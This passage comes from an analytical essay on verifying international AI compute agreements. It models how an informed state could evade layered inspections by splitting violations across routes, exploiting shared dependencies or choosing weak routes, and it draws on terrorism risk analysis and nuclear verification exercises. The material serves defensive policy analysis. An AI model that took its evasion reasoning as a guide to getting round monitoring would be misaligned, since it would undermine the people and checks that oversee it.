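The other exception is the gap mentioned earlier, where small violations on several routes add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues note that splitting a violation this way could make detection more or less likely, depending on the detection probabilities and how strongly they are correlated.

In the toy model with one layer per route, a state that makes no effort to evade detection has a 0.6 chance of being caught on any route. Suppose it splits the violation into three equal parts, one for each route, and the layers fail independently. If each layer detects its part with probability 0.3, the overall chance of detection rises to 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66. If each detects its part with probability 0.1, the overall chance falls to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27. Splitting lowers the state's chance of detection only if each layer's probability is below about 0.26.

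A state that knows the weak route has much less reason to split its violation. If it uses its unit there, it can commit the whole violation with a 0.06 risk of detection. Splitting would be less risky only if each part had less than about a 2 percent chance of detection. The states with the most reason to split are therefore those that have found no good weak point, or whose weak route can hide only part of what they need.

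If the three layers always detected or missed their parts together, the chance of detection at 0.3 each would be 0.3, instead of 0.66 for independent layers, and splitting would halve the state's original risk of 0.6. A shared dependency that made the layers fail at the same time would then help even a state that knew of no flaw in it.

The layers also differ in how well they detect small violations. Baker and colleagues judge that on-chip records and network taps might still reveal small-scale use of leading models. Analog sensors probably would not, because a small job can fall within their margin of error, and the layers that depend on people might fail because so few people would need to know. But a violation split over three routes is a larger project. If each route needed 50 different accomplices, and each accomplice had a 1 percent chance of telling the inspector, the chance of a report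 would rise from the 39 percent calculated earlier to 78 percent.

The proposed remedy is the buffer described earlier. With two claims, halving each threshold is enough. Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning whenever they divide a claim further, so with four claims each threshold might have to fall to a quarter. In that case, if the agreement limited undeclared work to what 10,000 chips can do, the inspector would have to notice work by 2,500 chips on each route. The sensors a state could exploit by splitting its violation might not be precise enough to detect that little.

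### Which AI layers might fail together

If the six layers are as independent as Baker and colleagues think, an AI agreement would resemble the redundant arrangement in the toy model, in which knowing the weakest layer helps a cheater little. But several of the layers would rely on the same suppliers, buildings or people.

The on-chip layer depends on the companies that make the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews how existing designs let a chip prove what it is running. The proof starts from secret keys that the manufacturer fuses into the AI chip, and a protected area in the server's main processor then checks the chip's reports. A flaw in either the AI chip or the processor could undermine the records. These records are supposed to cover three of the four claims, so a single flaw could weaken the layer on three routes.

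The off-chip layers only partly avoid this problem. The strongest network taps would intercept everything the AI chips exchange, but the hardware that carries this traffic is often proprietary or comes in the same package as the chip, so these taps would need the cooperation of the same designers. Taps placed further away would not, but they would capture less. The inspector may also want to re-run some of the state's work on the same model of chip, in which case a backdoor in that chip would also be present in her own trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest several checks against this, such as having the state convert its code to run on the inspector's hardware.

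The two off-chip layers have more in common with each other. Both would probably need trusted clusters, and both check that declared work obeys the rules by running evaluations on separate, secured chips. A poor set of evaluations would defeat both layers, however secure the hardware, and would defeat the on-chip layer too if it used the same tests. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest using different test data in different layers. Some designers are trying to remove the need for trusted chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. The design is still schematic and addresses two of the four claims, and someone would still have to analyse the evidence it collects.

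Several checks can also depend on the same site. Scher and Thiergart warn that checks on a data centre's total power draw would be ineffective if power-hungry work unrelated to AI took place on the same site. They also expect inspections and chip tracking to be harder if the data centre is part of a military base, because inspectors might learn military secrets. A state could therefore weaken several checks at once through its choice of where to put the chips, and it might have a legitimate reason for that choice. The same security cameras might guard both the AI chips and the monitoring devices, so a state that got past the cameras could tamper with both.

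Whistleblower programmes and interviews rely on the same employees. A state that confined a violation to a few loyal people would weaken both layers at once, much as one unit of effort cuts all three layers in the third arrangement of the toy model. It would also leave foreign intelligence services with fewer people to recruit. Those services could still intercept communications or break into computers, so national intelligence is probably the most independent of the six layers, though inspectors can't easily verify its findings.

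Layers of verification can fail together even if they share nothing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems, draws on older research into redundant software, in which Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, and later Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, showed that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Some violations may likewise be difficult for every layer to detect. For example, a small amount of forbidden work by a few trusted people could escape power sensors because it uses little power, and whistleblower programmes because few people know about it.

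Safety engineers measure this problem with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a cause in common with the failures of its backups. Each layer in the toy model misses 40 percent of violations when the state makes no effort to evade. If a tenth of those misses have a common cause that affects all three layers, the chance of detection with redundant layers falls from 0.94 to 0.91. If half of them do, it falls to 0.79, and if all of them do, three layers are no better than one. These figures assume that misses happen by chance, but a state that found the common cause could bring it about deliberately, as in the third arrangement, where the chance of detection falls to 0.17. Estimates of the beta factor from accidents would therefore understate the danger from an informed cheater.

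The technical layers might gain a new shared dependency if AI systems took over the analysis. Baker and colleagues consider using AI agents as auditors, partly because inspectors could erase the agents' memory of confidential information afterwards. *Who Audits Whom* cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven families of models carried roughly two independent votes. If the same were true of noticing violations, and each judge had a 60 percent chance of noticing one, 16 percent of violations would get past all nine, compared with about one in 3,800 if the judges were independent. Buying the auditors from several companies would not solve the problem, since these judges already came from seven families.

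## What the state's knowledge does to averaged estimates

An analyst who rates a verification regime has to average over flaws that may or may not exist, as she did with the network taps in the earlier example. Her estimate may fairly summarize what she knows and still mislead her about a state that knows more. The state can use its knowledge to choose a way to cheat, or to decide whether to cheat at all. These two uses affect the estimate quite differently.

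### Choosing a route

Suppose a state could break an agreement by four routes, one for each claim that inspectors have to check. An analyst has no idea how well they would check any of the claims, so she treats each route's detection probability as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Her estimate for every route is therefore 0.5. If the state knows no more than she does, it picks a route at random, and inspectors catch it half the time, as she expected.

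A state that knows all four probabilities takes the route with the lowest. The lowest exceeds a given value *x* only if all four do, which has probability (1 − *x*)⁴. Integrating this over *x* from 0 to 1 gives the average of the lowest, 1/5. The informed state therefore faces a 20 percent chance of detection on average, although the inspectors and their equipment are the same. With *n* routes the average is 1/(*n* + 1), so with nine routes it is 10 percent.

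To find this figure, the analyst has to take the lowest probability in each possible set of true probabilities, then average those lowest values. Picking the lowest of her own four estimates would give 0.5, because all four are 0.5. The correct result can never be higher than her lowest estimate, and it is usually lower. The gap depends largely on how uncertain she is. If she were sure that every route's probability lay between 0.4 and 0.6, her estimates would still be 0.5, but an informed state would face an average of 0.44.

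The gap also exists only because inspectors watch some routes better than others. If a single component determined how well they watched all four, so that the four probabilities were always equal, the state would face 0.5 on average whatever it knew. Shared dependencies badly weaken redundant layers, but here they would reduce the state's benefit from choosing a route.

### Knowing only part of it

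Real states will know some of the weak points and guess the rest. Suppose there are two routes, each equally likely to have a detection probability of 0.2 or 0.8. The state's engineers report whether each route is weak or strong, and each report is correct with probability *q*. The average detection probability is then 0.2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*), or 0.8 − 0.6*q*, for a route they call weak and 0.2 + 0.6*q* for a route they call strong.

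The state prefers a route that its engineers call weak, and it has at least one such route three times out of four. If it is going to cheat in any case, its overall chance of detection is

0.75 × (0.8 − 0.6*q*) + 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.6*q*) = 0.65 − 0.3*q*.

At *q* = 0.5 the reports are useless, and the chance of detection is 50 percent, the same as the analyst's average. Perfect reports lower it to 35 percent rather than 20, because both routes are strong a quarter of the time. As in the earlier inspection game, engineers who are right three times out of four give the state half the benefit of perfect reports, which here means a 42.5 percent chance of detection.

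A state may instead know some routes perfectly and others not at all. In the earlier example, four routes have detection probabilities anywhere between 0 and 1. If the state has measured only one, it takes that route when the probability is below 0.5 and otherwise tries one of the others, where it expects 0.5. It therefore faces an average of 0.25 half the time and 0.5 the other half, or 0.375 overall. The overall average falls to 0.29 if it has measured two routes, 0.23 with three and 0.20 with all four.

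Measuring a single route thus gives the state about two-fifths of what it could gain from measuring them all. A secretive government may never manage to rank every weak point, but the analyst's average is much too high even if the government's engineers understand only one set of sensors well and know nothing about the rest of the regime.

### Choosing whether to cheat

So far we have assumed that the state will cheat whatever the risk. Most states will presumably weigh the risk first. In the next example, there is a single route whose detection probability could again lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the state is the one from the earlier examples, which is deterred by a detection probability of at least one-third.

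The analyst estimates the chance of detection at 0.5, well above the one-third needed for deterrence, and concludes that inspections would deter the state. She is right if the state knows only what she knows. A state that knows the true chance cheats whenever it is below one-third, which happens in a third of cases. In those cases the chance is spread evenly between 0 and one-third, so inspectors catch one-sixth of the violations on average.

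That 17 percent is the probability of detection given a violation, so it covers only the cases in which the state chooses to cheat. It is lower than the analyst's 50 percent, even though she was right about the equipment, because her average includes the strong versions of the layer, which the state does not cheat against.

When there is more than one route, the state's choice of route and its choice of whether to cheat both affect the detection rate. With four routes, an informed state complies only if all of them are above the threshold, which has probability (2/3)⁴, or about 20 percent. It cheats in the other 80 percent of cases, and inspectors catch it in about 13 percent of those. An analyst who allowed for the choice of route but not the choice of whether to cheat would have estimated a detection rate of 20 percent. One who allowed for neither would have estimated 50 percent and expected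 no violations.

The detection probability given a violation also depends on how much risk of being caught the state will accept. A state that accepts a risk of at most one-quarter cheats on the single route in a quarter of cases, and inspectors catch one in eight of those violations. It breaks the agreement less often than a state with a threshold of one-third, but gets away with a larger share of its violations because it cheats only when the risk is lower. Harsher penalties would make states accept less risk, so inspectors would find a smaller share of the violations that still took place. An observer who looked only at that share might think the inspections had got worse.

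Partial knowledge has a much more abrupt effect here than on the choice of route. In the example with two routes at 0.2 or 0.8, a route that the engineers call weak is below the one-third threshold only if *q* is greater than about 0.78. If the engineers are right 75 percent of the time, the state doesn't cheat, because even a route they call weak carries a 35 percent risk. If they are right 80 percent of the time, a difference an analyst would find hard to detect, the risk is 32 percent and the state cheats in three cases out of four.

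### When knowledge prevents a violation

An informed state can also learn that cheating is a bad idea. Suppose the analyst believes that the detection probability on a single route lies anywhere between 0 and 0.6. Her average is 0.3, just under the threshold, so a state that knows no more than she does always cheats, and inspectors catch it 30 percent of the time.

A state that knows the true detection rate cheats only when that rate is below one-third, which happens in 56 percent of cases. Inspectors catch only one-sixth of those violations, so undetected violations occur in 46 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent when the state doesn't know the rate. The inspector would therefore gain by telling the state how likely her layer was to detect a violation.

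On a single route, better knowledge can only increase violations if the average chance of detection would deter the state, and can only reduce them if it would not. This no longer holds with several routes, because the state has more chances of finding a weak one. With two routes whose detection probabilities lie between 0 and 0.6, an informed state violates undetected in 69 percent of cases, about as often as an uninformed one. With four routes, it does so in 86 percent.

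| Routes and range of detection probabilities | What the state knows | It cheats in | Inspectors catch it, if it cheats, in | Undetected violations in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One route, 0 to 1 | The average | 0% | – | 0% |
| One route, 0 to 1 | The true figure | 33% | 17% | 28% |
| Four routes, 0 to 1 | The average | 0% | – | 0% |
| Four routes, 0 to 1 | The true figures | 80% | 13% | 69% |
| One route, 0 to 0.6 | The average | 100% | 30% | 70% |
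| One route, 0 to 0.6 | The true figure | 56% | 17% | 46% |
| Four routes, 0 to 0.6 | The average | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| Four routes, 0 to 0.6 | The true figures | 96% | 11% | 86% |

On the single route, where the detection probability ranges from 0 to 0.6, inspectors catch 17 percent of violations if the state knows that probability and 30 percent if it doesn't, but fewer violations go undetected when it knows. Neither figure describes the regime properly without the share of cases in which the state cheats. The ranges are invented, and an analyst who thought middling detection probabilities were more likely than extreme ones would get smaller differences.

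### The same argument about terrorists

Risk analysts in the United States argued about much the same problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Engineers had long used probabilistic risk analysis for reactors and other machines, breaking an accident into steps, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results. A 2004 presidential directive required regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons, and the Department of Homeland Security based its assessment mainly on this method. The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the work. In 2008 the Council's committee recommended treating terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch the defences. It thought analysts should work out the probability of an attack from the terrorists' aims instead of simply asking experts for a figure.

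In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (*Risk Analysis*, 2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the use of expert probabilities. They define risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, times the resulting damage. In their view, every probability expresses someone's degree of belief given what she currently knows. They see "no fundamental difference" between an analyst's probability for an attack and her probability for a burst pipe, since both depend on her information.

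They recognise that terrorists, unlike pipes, can adapt to defences. They write that analysts must reassess the probabilities whenever the defences change, and that it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a change or adjusted their plans to it. They therefore suggest showing decision makers any revised figures next to the original ones. They also recommend using several kinds of model, including game theory, and argue that none is enough alone.

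*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a small example. An attacker can attempt either attack A or attack B, but not both. Everyone believes that A has a 30 percent chance of success and B a 60 percent chance. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

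On these figures the attacker should choose B, and the defender should protect heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can learn beforehand whether B would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and carries it out. With probability 0.4 he learns that it wouldn't, and tries A instead. Heavy protection against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives on average. Light protection against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 576,000. The defender's estimates of 30 and 60 percent were correct, but relying on them to choose heavy protection against B saves 36,000 fewer lives on average.

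If the attacker's research could only shift the chances a little, say from 60 percent to either 40 or 80, he would choose B whatever he found, and heavy protection against B would be right after all. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox use the term "uncertainty set" for the range of attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows. In the example, the probability that the attacker chooses A may be 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on which of the two attacks he can investigate. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst result over the set is least bad. The table shows the expected number of deaths under their assumptions.

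| Defence | Attacker can investigate neither | He can investigate only B | He can investigate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Light protection against both is the robust choice, with at most 144,000 deaths compared with up to 342,000 for heavy protection against B alone. But if the attacker cannot investigate anything, light protection against both leads to 60,000 more deaths than heavy protection against B alone.

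Brown and Cox also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both attacks, because he may then discover that neither would work and not attack. This happens with probability 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 percent. Their figures do not support the claim if risk means deaths. An attacker who can investigate both options succeeds 72 percent of the time, against 60 percent if he can investigate neither, and he gives up only attacks that would have failed. An adversary's knowledge helps the other side only if it leads him to abandon attempts that might have succeeded, as it does with the state on a single route between 0 and 0.6.

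In another example, imaginary historical records make a defender seem more vulnerable to attacks of type A, which succeeded 46 percent of the time, than to those of type B, which succeeded 11 percent of the time, because elite attackers made most of the attempts at A and ordinary attackers made most of those at B. Elite attackers succeeded 50 percent of the time with A and 91 percent with B, and ordinary attackers 5 percent with A and 10 percent with B. Both groups did about twice as well with B, and a defender who strengthened her defences against A would push attackers towards B.

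An inspectorate could make this mistake if it ranked routes by how often it had caught violations on each, since skilled and clumsy governments may prefer different routes. One weakness of the example is that the elite attackers tried A a thousand times and B only 11 times, although B worked far better for them. Attackers who used what they knew would probably not have done this unless B took far more resources.

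### The rejoinder

Ezell and Collins (2011) defended the original paper in a one-page *Letter to the Editor*. Going by the passages that Brown and Cox quote from it, they complained that the critics had repackaged limitations the original paper had already admitted. They called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. They wrote that toy examples do not prove that the recommended methods would work on the scale of a real terrorism assessment. They also rejected the suggestion that analysts' judgements are less useful than random guesses, and pointed to a forecasting programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that required 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision.

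Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of what terrorists know when the terrorists know more. Brown and Cox argued that a toy example is enough to disprove a general claim. On the DARPA programme, they quoted an evaluation which found that naive models could come close to the required scores by relying on what had happened before, but would miss the start and end of every conflict.

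The claim that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they lack is too strong, as Brown and Cox's own example shows. To work out that light protection saves 576,000 lives, the defender only has to know that the attacker can investigate B, not what he has discovered. Likewise, the analyst with four unknown routes can calculate that an informed state faces 20 percent without knowing which route is weak, using the same information that gave her 50. So Ezell and colleagues are right that a probability conditional on the analyst's own knowledge can describe an adversary.

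In practice, however, their formula makes the mistake easy. An analyst who fills in its terms one by one might estimate that the state cheats on the single route in a third of cases and that the layer misses half of all violations on average, and conclude that undetected violations should occur in 17 percent of cases. The correct figure is 28 percent, because the state cheats exactly when the layer is weak. The formula requires the chance that an attack succeeds given that it occurs, which would give the right answer, but an engineer who has tested the equipment can easily supply its general failure rate instead without noticing the difference.

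The rejoinder's argument about scale is stronger. A correct calculation requires someone to estimate the odds of what the adversary will find out. For an AI agreement, this would mean guessing what a government's engineers will learn about chips and sensors, some of which nobody has built yet. Brown and Cox propose hedging over all plausible sets of odds instead of looking for a single one, but someone would still have to guess which sets are plausible.

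### The weak-link rule and the worst case

The best-known shortcut for rating an AI agreement is the weak-link rule. Baker and colleagues, who apply it to their four claims, say that a regime's chance of detecting a violation is approximately that of the claim on which detection is least likely, because a rational state would choose to cheat there. Apart from the two exceptions described earlier, the rule also requires the state to know which claim is the weak one, a condition they don't mention. If a state without that knowledge chose at random among three routes with an 80 percent chance of detection and one with a 20 percent chance, it would take the weak route only a quarter of the time, and its overall chance of detection would be 65 percent rather than 20.

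Assuming that the state will choose the route with the lowest probability of detection is reasonably cautious, since the state will often know its own facilities better than anyone. But this rule gives an informed cheater's risk only if the analyst applies it to the true probabilities, which she doesn't have. She can only apply it to her averages, which gives her the lowest average. With four routes at an estimated 0.5 each, the rule gives 0.5, but an informed state faces 0.2. She may believe that she has planned for the most dangerous opponent when she has planned for one who knows only what she knows. The error grows with her uncertainty, which will be high for hardware that nobody has tested against a hostile government.

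Worst-case reasoning avoids that error but can go too far. If the analyst thinks a route's detection probability could be anything between 0 and 1, the worst case is 0, and every regime with such a route scores 0 however good the rest of it is. Worst-case reasoning can also mislead when the range is narrower. If both routes in one regime certainly have a detection probability of 0.25, and each route in another has either 0.2 or 0.8, the worst case is 0.25 in the first regime and 0.2 in the second, so a cautious planner would choose the first.

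A regime in which both routes have a detection probability of 0.25 does worse than one in which the routes are uncertain, whether the state has no private knowledge or perfect knowledge. A state that cheats when its chance of detection is below one-third always cheats under the first regime, and it escapes detection 75 percent of the time. Under the uncertain regime, a state that knows only the average complies. A state that knows everything cheats in three-quarters of cases and escapes in 80 percent of them, so it cheats undetected 60 percent of the time.

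The planner went wrong by assuming the worst about the equipment, for which she has at least rough odds. It makes more sense to keep those odds and assume the worst only about what the state knows, for which she may have none. Brown and Cox do roughly this, keeping the 30 and 60 percent and varying only what the attacker can investigate. The planner still has to work out more than one case, because an informed state is usually, but not always, the more dangerous opponent. On the single route between 0 and 0.6, the uninformed state was more dangerous, with undetected violations in 70 percent of cases against 46 percent for the informed state.

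### Two figures instead of one

An analyst could report two estimates of the chance of detection, one for a state that knows no more than she does and one for a state that knows everything. Regimes with the same average can differ on the second. Suppose a state will cheat in any case and can choose between two routes. If both routes are known to have a detection probability of 0.5, both estimates are 50 percent. If each route's probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, independently of the other's, the estimates are 50 and 35 percent. The 15-point difference measures how far the regime depends on the state's ignorance, and is a sign that the first estimate may not last once the state's engineers have had a few years with the equipment.

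Weighting the two estimates by the probability that the state is informed, *w*, works if the state will cheat in any case. The merged estimate is then 0.5 − 0.15*w*. The method fails when the state decides whether to cheat, because a lower probability that it is informed makes violations rarer but doesn't raise the chance of catching one. For example, suppose there are four routes with detection chances between 0 and 1, and an uninformed state always complies. Violations occur in 8 percent of cases if one state in ten is informed, and in 72 percent if nine in ten are. Inspectors catch 13 percent of the violations either way, because informed states commit all of them.

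An estimate should probably come as two pairs of numbers, one for an uninformed state and one for an informed state. Each pair would give the chance that the state cheats and the chance that inspectors catch it if it does. Estimating the chance of cheating requires assumptions about the state's gains and losses, which analysts often know only very roughly. Analysts who distrust such assumptions could leave that number out and give only the risk of being caught that each kind of state would face on its best route to cheating. Readers could then judge for themselves whether that risk would deter a government.

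The analyst should also state how hard she assumes the cheater tries. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, states that its estimates of how well inspectors could find an undeclared data centre are for a facility that nobody has deliberately concealed, and that concealment would make detection harder. It says that inspectors could not fully rule out even a hidden facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips), though it considers one that large difficult to hide.

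The same survey gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of the 20.2 million chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them, and according to the survey, much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too. That would leave on the order of a million chips for a hidden cluster. If the production figures are right, this limit holds however well a state understands the inspectors' methods. It is very loose, since by the survey's estimate a cluster a tenth that size would already be difficult to conceal.

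There is a good argument for using numbers, even rough ones, because readers can easily misunderstand verbal estimates. Ezell and colleagues recall a 1951 US intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, told the State Department that he had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour. The department had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked his co-authors what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Baker and colleagues' judgement that the technical layers "will likely be circumventable" for now could be misunderstood in the same way, and it doesn't specify who would be circumventing them or how much that party would know.

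### Where an average still works

Averaged estimates are right for violations that nobody planned around the inspections. A company might leave a training run out of its declaration by mistake, or misread a rule about which models need approval. Such errors fall on strong and weak routes alike, so inspectors should find about as many as the averages predict. The averages may be wrong for a company that hides work from its own government, because the company runs the data centre and may know the weak points better than the government does.

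Using averages also does little harm where several independent layers guard the same route. Suppose that each layer's detection probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the state knows all of these probabilities and cheats when its overall chance of being caught is below one-third. With one layer, it cheats in 33 percent of cases. With two layers, it cheats in 6 percent, because both have to be weak at once, and with three in less than 1 percent. An analyst who used the average probabilities would conclude that inspections deter the state, and with three layers she would almost always be right. If a shared component gave all three layers the same detection probability, the state would cheat in about 13 percent of cases, even if the layers still missed violations independently of one another.

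An average can be useless for deciding what to improve. Suppose again that each of the two routes is at 0.2 or 0.8, and that engineers have the money for one of two projects. They could raise the sound version of each layer from 0.8 to 1, or the flawed version from 0.2 to 0.4. Both projects lift the average on each route from 0.5 to 0.6. Against an informed state that will cheat in any case, improving the sound version raises the chance of detection from 35 to 40 percent, and improving the flawed version raises it to 50 percent. If a one-third chance of detection is enough to deter the state, improving the flawed version stops it from cheating, while improving the sound version still leaves it cheating in three cases out of four.

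## Ways to narrow the knowledge gap

An inspector who knows less than the state she inspects can learn more herself, limit what the state learns, or arrange the layers of verification so that a flaw the state knows about does less damage. Nuclear inspectors have tried most of these measures in some form. The closest models for AI come from research on verifying warhead dismantlement, where a government has to let foreign inspectors measure objects they are not allowed to see.

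### Teaching the inspector

The most direct measure is to give a team of testers the access the inspected state would have. The team would take a batch of network taps or sensors, dismantle some, and run the rest for months in a data centre while trying to hide undeclared work from them. It would report its findings before anyone installed the devices under the agreement. The testers would have to imitate a state that controls the building, the power supply and perhaps the chip factory.

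Before IAEA inspectors may use a new device, analysts study its vulnerabilities and assume that the attacker is the plant's operator, helped by the host state. If the operator is going to share the device, the IAEA requires another study of the arrangement as it will work in practice, and the deputy director general for safeguards has to approve it. The IAEA warns that an operator or government that can read the data directly may find it easier to get round the safeguards.

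Testing of this kind has hardly begun for AI. Baker and colleagues reported that most of the technical problems they list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Funders had granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and expected to spend another $2 million to $10 million on hardware mechanisms. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects first, then attacks by the world's best experts, perhaps through an international contest or intelligence agencies, and only then mass production, because any flaw found later would already be in every unit.

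How much testing helps depends on how thorough it is. Suppose a device has five flaws, and the state's engineers would find each one with probability 0.6. Without testing, the state is 99 percent likely to know of at least one. Suppose a test team also finds each flaw with probability 0.6, independently of the state, and the inspector repairs whatever the team finds. The state still knows of an unrepaired flaw with probability 1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.6)⁵, or 75 percent. If the team finds each flaw with probability 0.9, the figure falls to 27 percent.

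A simpler device helps as much as a better team. If the device had only one flaw, even the weaker team would bring the figure down to 24 percent. Baker and colleagues note, for example, that some programs that keep users of a shared computer apart have tens of thousands of lines of code, while the Linux operating system has millions. The benefit of testing is probably greater than these figures suggest, because both teams would tend to find the same obvious flaws.

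Finding a flaw helps much less than repairing it. In the earlier two-route example, an inspector who learned which check was weak raised the chance of detection only from 10 to 16 percent. If she could then make the weak check as good as the strong one, the chance would rise to 40 percent.

Inspectors also need to learn about buildings and procedures, which they can do through exercises in which friendly countries play the two sides. For the UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, the two countries invented a treaty between a nuclear-armed state, "Torland", and a state without nuclear weapons, "Luvania". In 2009 British experts played inspectors from Luvania and monitored the dismantling of a mock weapon in Norway, according to a presentation published by JAEA (2016), Japan's nuclear research agency. The two countries then swapped roles, and in December 2010 Norwegian inspectors visited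 a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper by Norway and the United Kingdom for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, describes a visit that went badly for the inspectors. The hosts had been told to put security first and not to volunteer help. They did not hand over plans of the building, and their ambiguous language led to misunderstandings about the building's purpose. They would not discuss how the weapon containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals and radiation detectors would work on them. The inspectors also could not identify routes for diverting material, wondered whether the hosts could fake a measurement, and left without a suitable inspection strategy.

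Although nobody in the exercise was trying to cheat, the two countries concluded that inspectors would need several visits, and long discussions before the first one. A similar exercise in a data centre would need no new technology, and inspectors could use it to learn what they would fail to understand about a facility while the answers were still easy to get.

Testers find only the flaws they think to look for, so the inspector could also pay others to report flaws. Companies that offer such rewards rarely pay more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws, according to Baker and colleagues. A government planning a violation could easily outbid that, and it can threaten its own engineers as well as pay them. Rewards would therefore mostly attract researchers outside that country.

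An agreement could oblige each party to report flaws it finds in monitoring devices. Inspectors could rarely prove a breach, because they would have to show what the state's engineers knew. The agreement would also have to override national rules on vulnerabilities, such as the Chinese rules that may stop an engineer from telling foreign inspectors about a flaw. But the duty would at least give honest engineers a lawful way to report flaws.

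### Open and secret tests

If an inspector publishes her methods, outside experts can find their flaws, but so can the inspected state. The state will suspect that her equipment does more than she admits if she keeps them secret. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, sets the rule that neither side may put a "black box", a part that the other side does not fully understand, into a measuring device. Applied strictly, that rule would forbid secret tests.

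One compromise is to make the verification machinery open and keep only the test questions secret. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this among its best practices. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives two reasons for keeping the questions secret. A state that knew them could "teach to the test", and its models could then pass without obeying the spirit of the rule. Some questions are also dangerous, such as those that test what a model knows about biological weapons.

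The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated part of the method. Each party could inspect the code, which then ran on private data from several organisations without revealing any organisation's data to the others. Under an AI agreement, a state could check in this way, without seeing the questions, that a test would send out only the agreed result.

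The inspector also has to be sure that the state submits the model it actually uses. Harack proposes a cryptographic commitment, a digital fingerprint that identifies a set of data without revealing it. The state's hardware would produce fingerprints as it worked. Later, the state would bring its data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where computers would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints, run the inspector's tests and report only the outcome. The state would still learn something from each result. If it could submit many versions of a model and see which passed, it could gradually work out what the tests look for, so the inspector would have to limit the number of attempts or keep changing the tests.

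Harack thinks the confidential computing in current chips is probably good enough for commercial models, but he warns against relying on it if the United States or China seriously tried to break it. The neutral data centre is meant for that case, and nobody has built one.

Even honest results can reveal more than the inspected state wants. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that aggregate reports on chip use might show a rival how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. He expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears such inferences hands over less data, inspectors become less sure that it complies, and critics at home demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of espionage. He wants regimes to let the inspected state verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but concedes it is only a conjecture that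 this would be effective against a government.

Daley also suggests how to publish the results of attacks on the equipment without helping cheats. A panel that both sides trust would run the sensitive tests and release only its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. But any expert on the panel who works for an inspected government will learn the flaws too. Unless the flaws are repaired quickly, the panel could reveal to that state a flaw it might not have found itself.

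### Keeping the state in the dark

Each side wants to be the last to examine a measuring device in private. The host wants to be sure that the device cannot leak its secrets, and the inspector wants to be sure that the host has not altered it. MacArthur and colleagues propose a way to satisfy both:

1. The two sides design the device together, and each receives an identical reference copy.
2. The host checks several copies of the device in private.
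3. The inspector picks one of these copies at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
4. The inspector's laboratory examines the copies she took home, and can take them apart to see whether they match the design.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy together at the host's site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The inspector does not have to open the device she uses, because she can examine other copies of it and the host cannot know in advance which copy she will use. Suppose the host prepares ten copies and secretly alters some of them. It succeeds if she uses an altered copy and takes home only unaltered ones. If she takes one copy home, the host does best to alter five, which gives it a 28 percent chance of success (0.5 × 5/9) and a 50 percent chance of discovery. If she takes three home, its best chance of success is 13 percent,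 with two altered copies. These figures assume that her laboratory always recognises an altered copy.

Like the sampling of chips, the random draw does not help against a flaw in the common design. A state that planned to cheat could try to introduce such a flaw during the joint design of the device, so that stage depends on the host's goodwill even though the draw does not. MacArthur and colleagues assume that both parties are committed to the agreement and do not consider other cases.

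The inspector also has to guard her copies from the moment she picks them, in a building the host controls. MacArthur and colleagues admit that this can become cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody understands the practical side of random selection well. Operators may also object. Tolk and Merkle, in *The impact of safeguards authentication measures on the facility operator*, note that the IAEA's staff need direct access to their equipment and must severely limit the operator's access to it, which can disrupt the plant.

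Hosts may still accept random selection in exchange for control over other parts of the inspection. In the 2010 exercise, the British hosts insisted on supplying and operating the inspection equipment but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection, according to slides published by the UK government (2012).

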